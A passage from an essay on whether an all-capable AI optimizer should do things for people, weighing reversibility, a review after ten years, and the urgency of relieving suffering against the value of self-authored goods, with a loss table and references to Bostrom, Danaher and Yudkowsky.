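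Irreversible choices need more care. Suppose the figures above cover 40 years, so that giving up the goods loses one unit a year if they matter, and keeping them loses a quarter of a unit a year. Suppose also that after ten years people will find out whether the goods matter, and can change course if they have kept the means to. The table shows the expected total loss under four policies, first with these figures and then with the annual loss from keeping the goods doubled.

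| Policy | Keeping costs 0.25 a year | Keeping costs 0.5 a year |
|---|---|---|
| Give the goods up permanently | 12 | 12 |
| Keep the goods permanently | 10 | 20 |
| Give them up, then review after ten years | 5.25 | 7.5 |
| Keep them, then review after ten years | 4.75 | 9.5 |

In both columns, the policies that include a review do better than the permanent ones. Being able to change course later matters more than keeping the goods at the start. An optimizer's methods are therefore worse when they are harder to reverse. It could stop finishing people's boats at any time, but if it had removed their wish to build boats, nobody would ask it to stop. And if people had lost the skills and habits of running their own lives, they might be unable to resume doing so.

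Ten years is an optimistic guess, given how long philosophers have argued about wellbeing. If nobody ever learns the answer, a review adds nothing in this calculation. But people might learn other useful things in the meantime, such as how they feel about a life in which an optimizer completes everything for them.

Caution does harm if it delays the relief of suffering. In the Clearer Thinking interview, Bostrom says that getting rid of the bad things in human and animal life might be reason enough to want a solved world, whatever else it contained. Someone who will die in pain next year can't wait for a review, and her loss is as irreversible as any loss of autonomy.

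Suppose a researcher wants to spend ten years finding a cure that an optimizer could provide tonight. With p at 0.3 and L at 40, her expected loss from being handed the cure is 12. If a thousand patients would each lose one unit during the wait, their total loss would be 1,000, and L would have to be above 3,333 to justify letting her carry on. Danaher similarly argues that if self-driving cars turn out to be much safer, people would have no right to endanger others by insisting on driving themselves. Yudkowsky, who cares a great deal about steering his own life, writes that he would not mind whether he or an AI cured cancer.

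The case for keeping self-authored goods is therefore strongest where the person who wants to do something also bears most of the harm from doing it slowly or badly. This is true of the woman's boat and of her choices about work, friends and where to live. An optimizer could cure the patients tonight and still let her build the boat herself.
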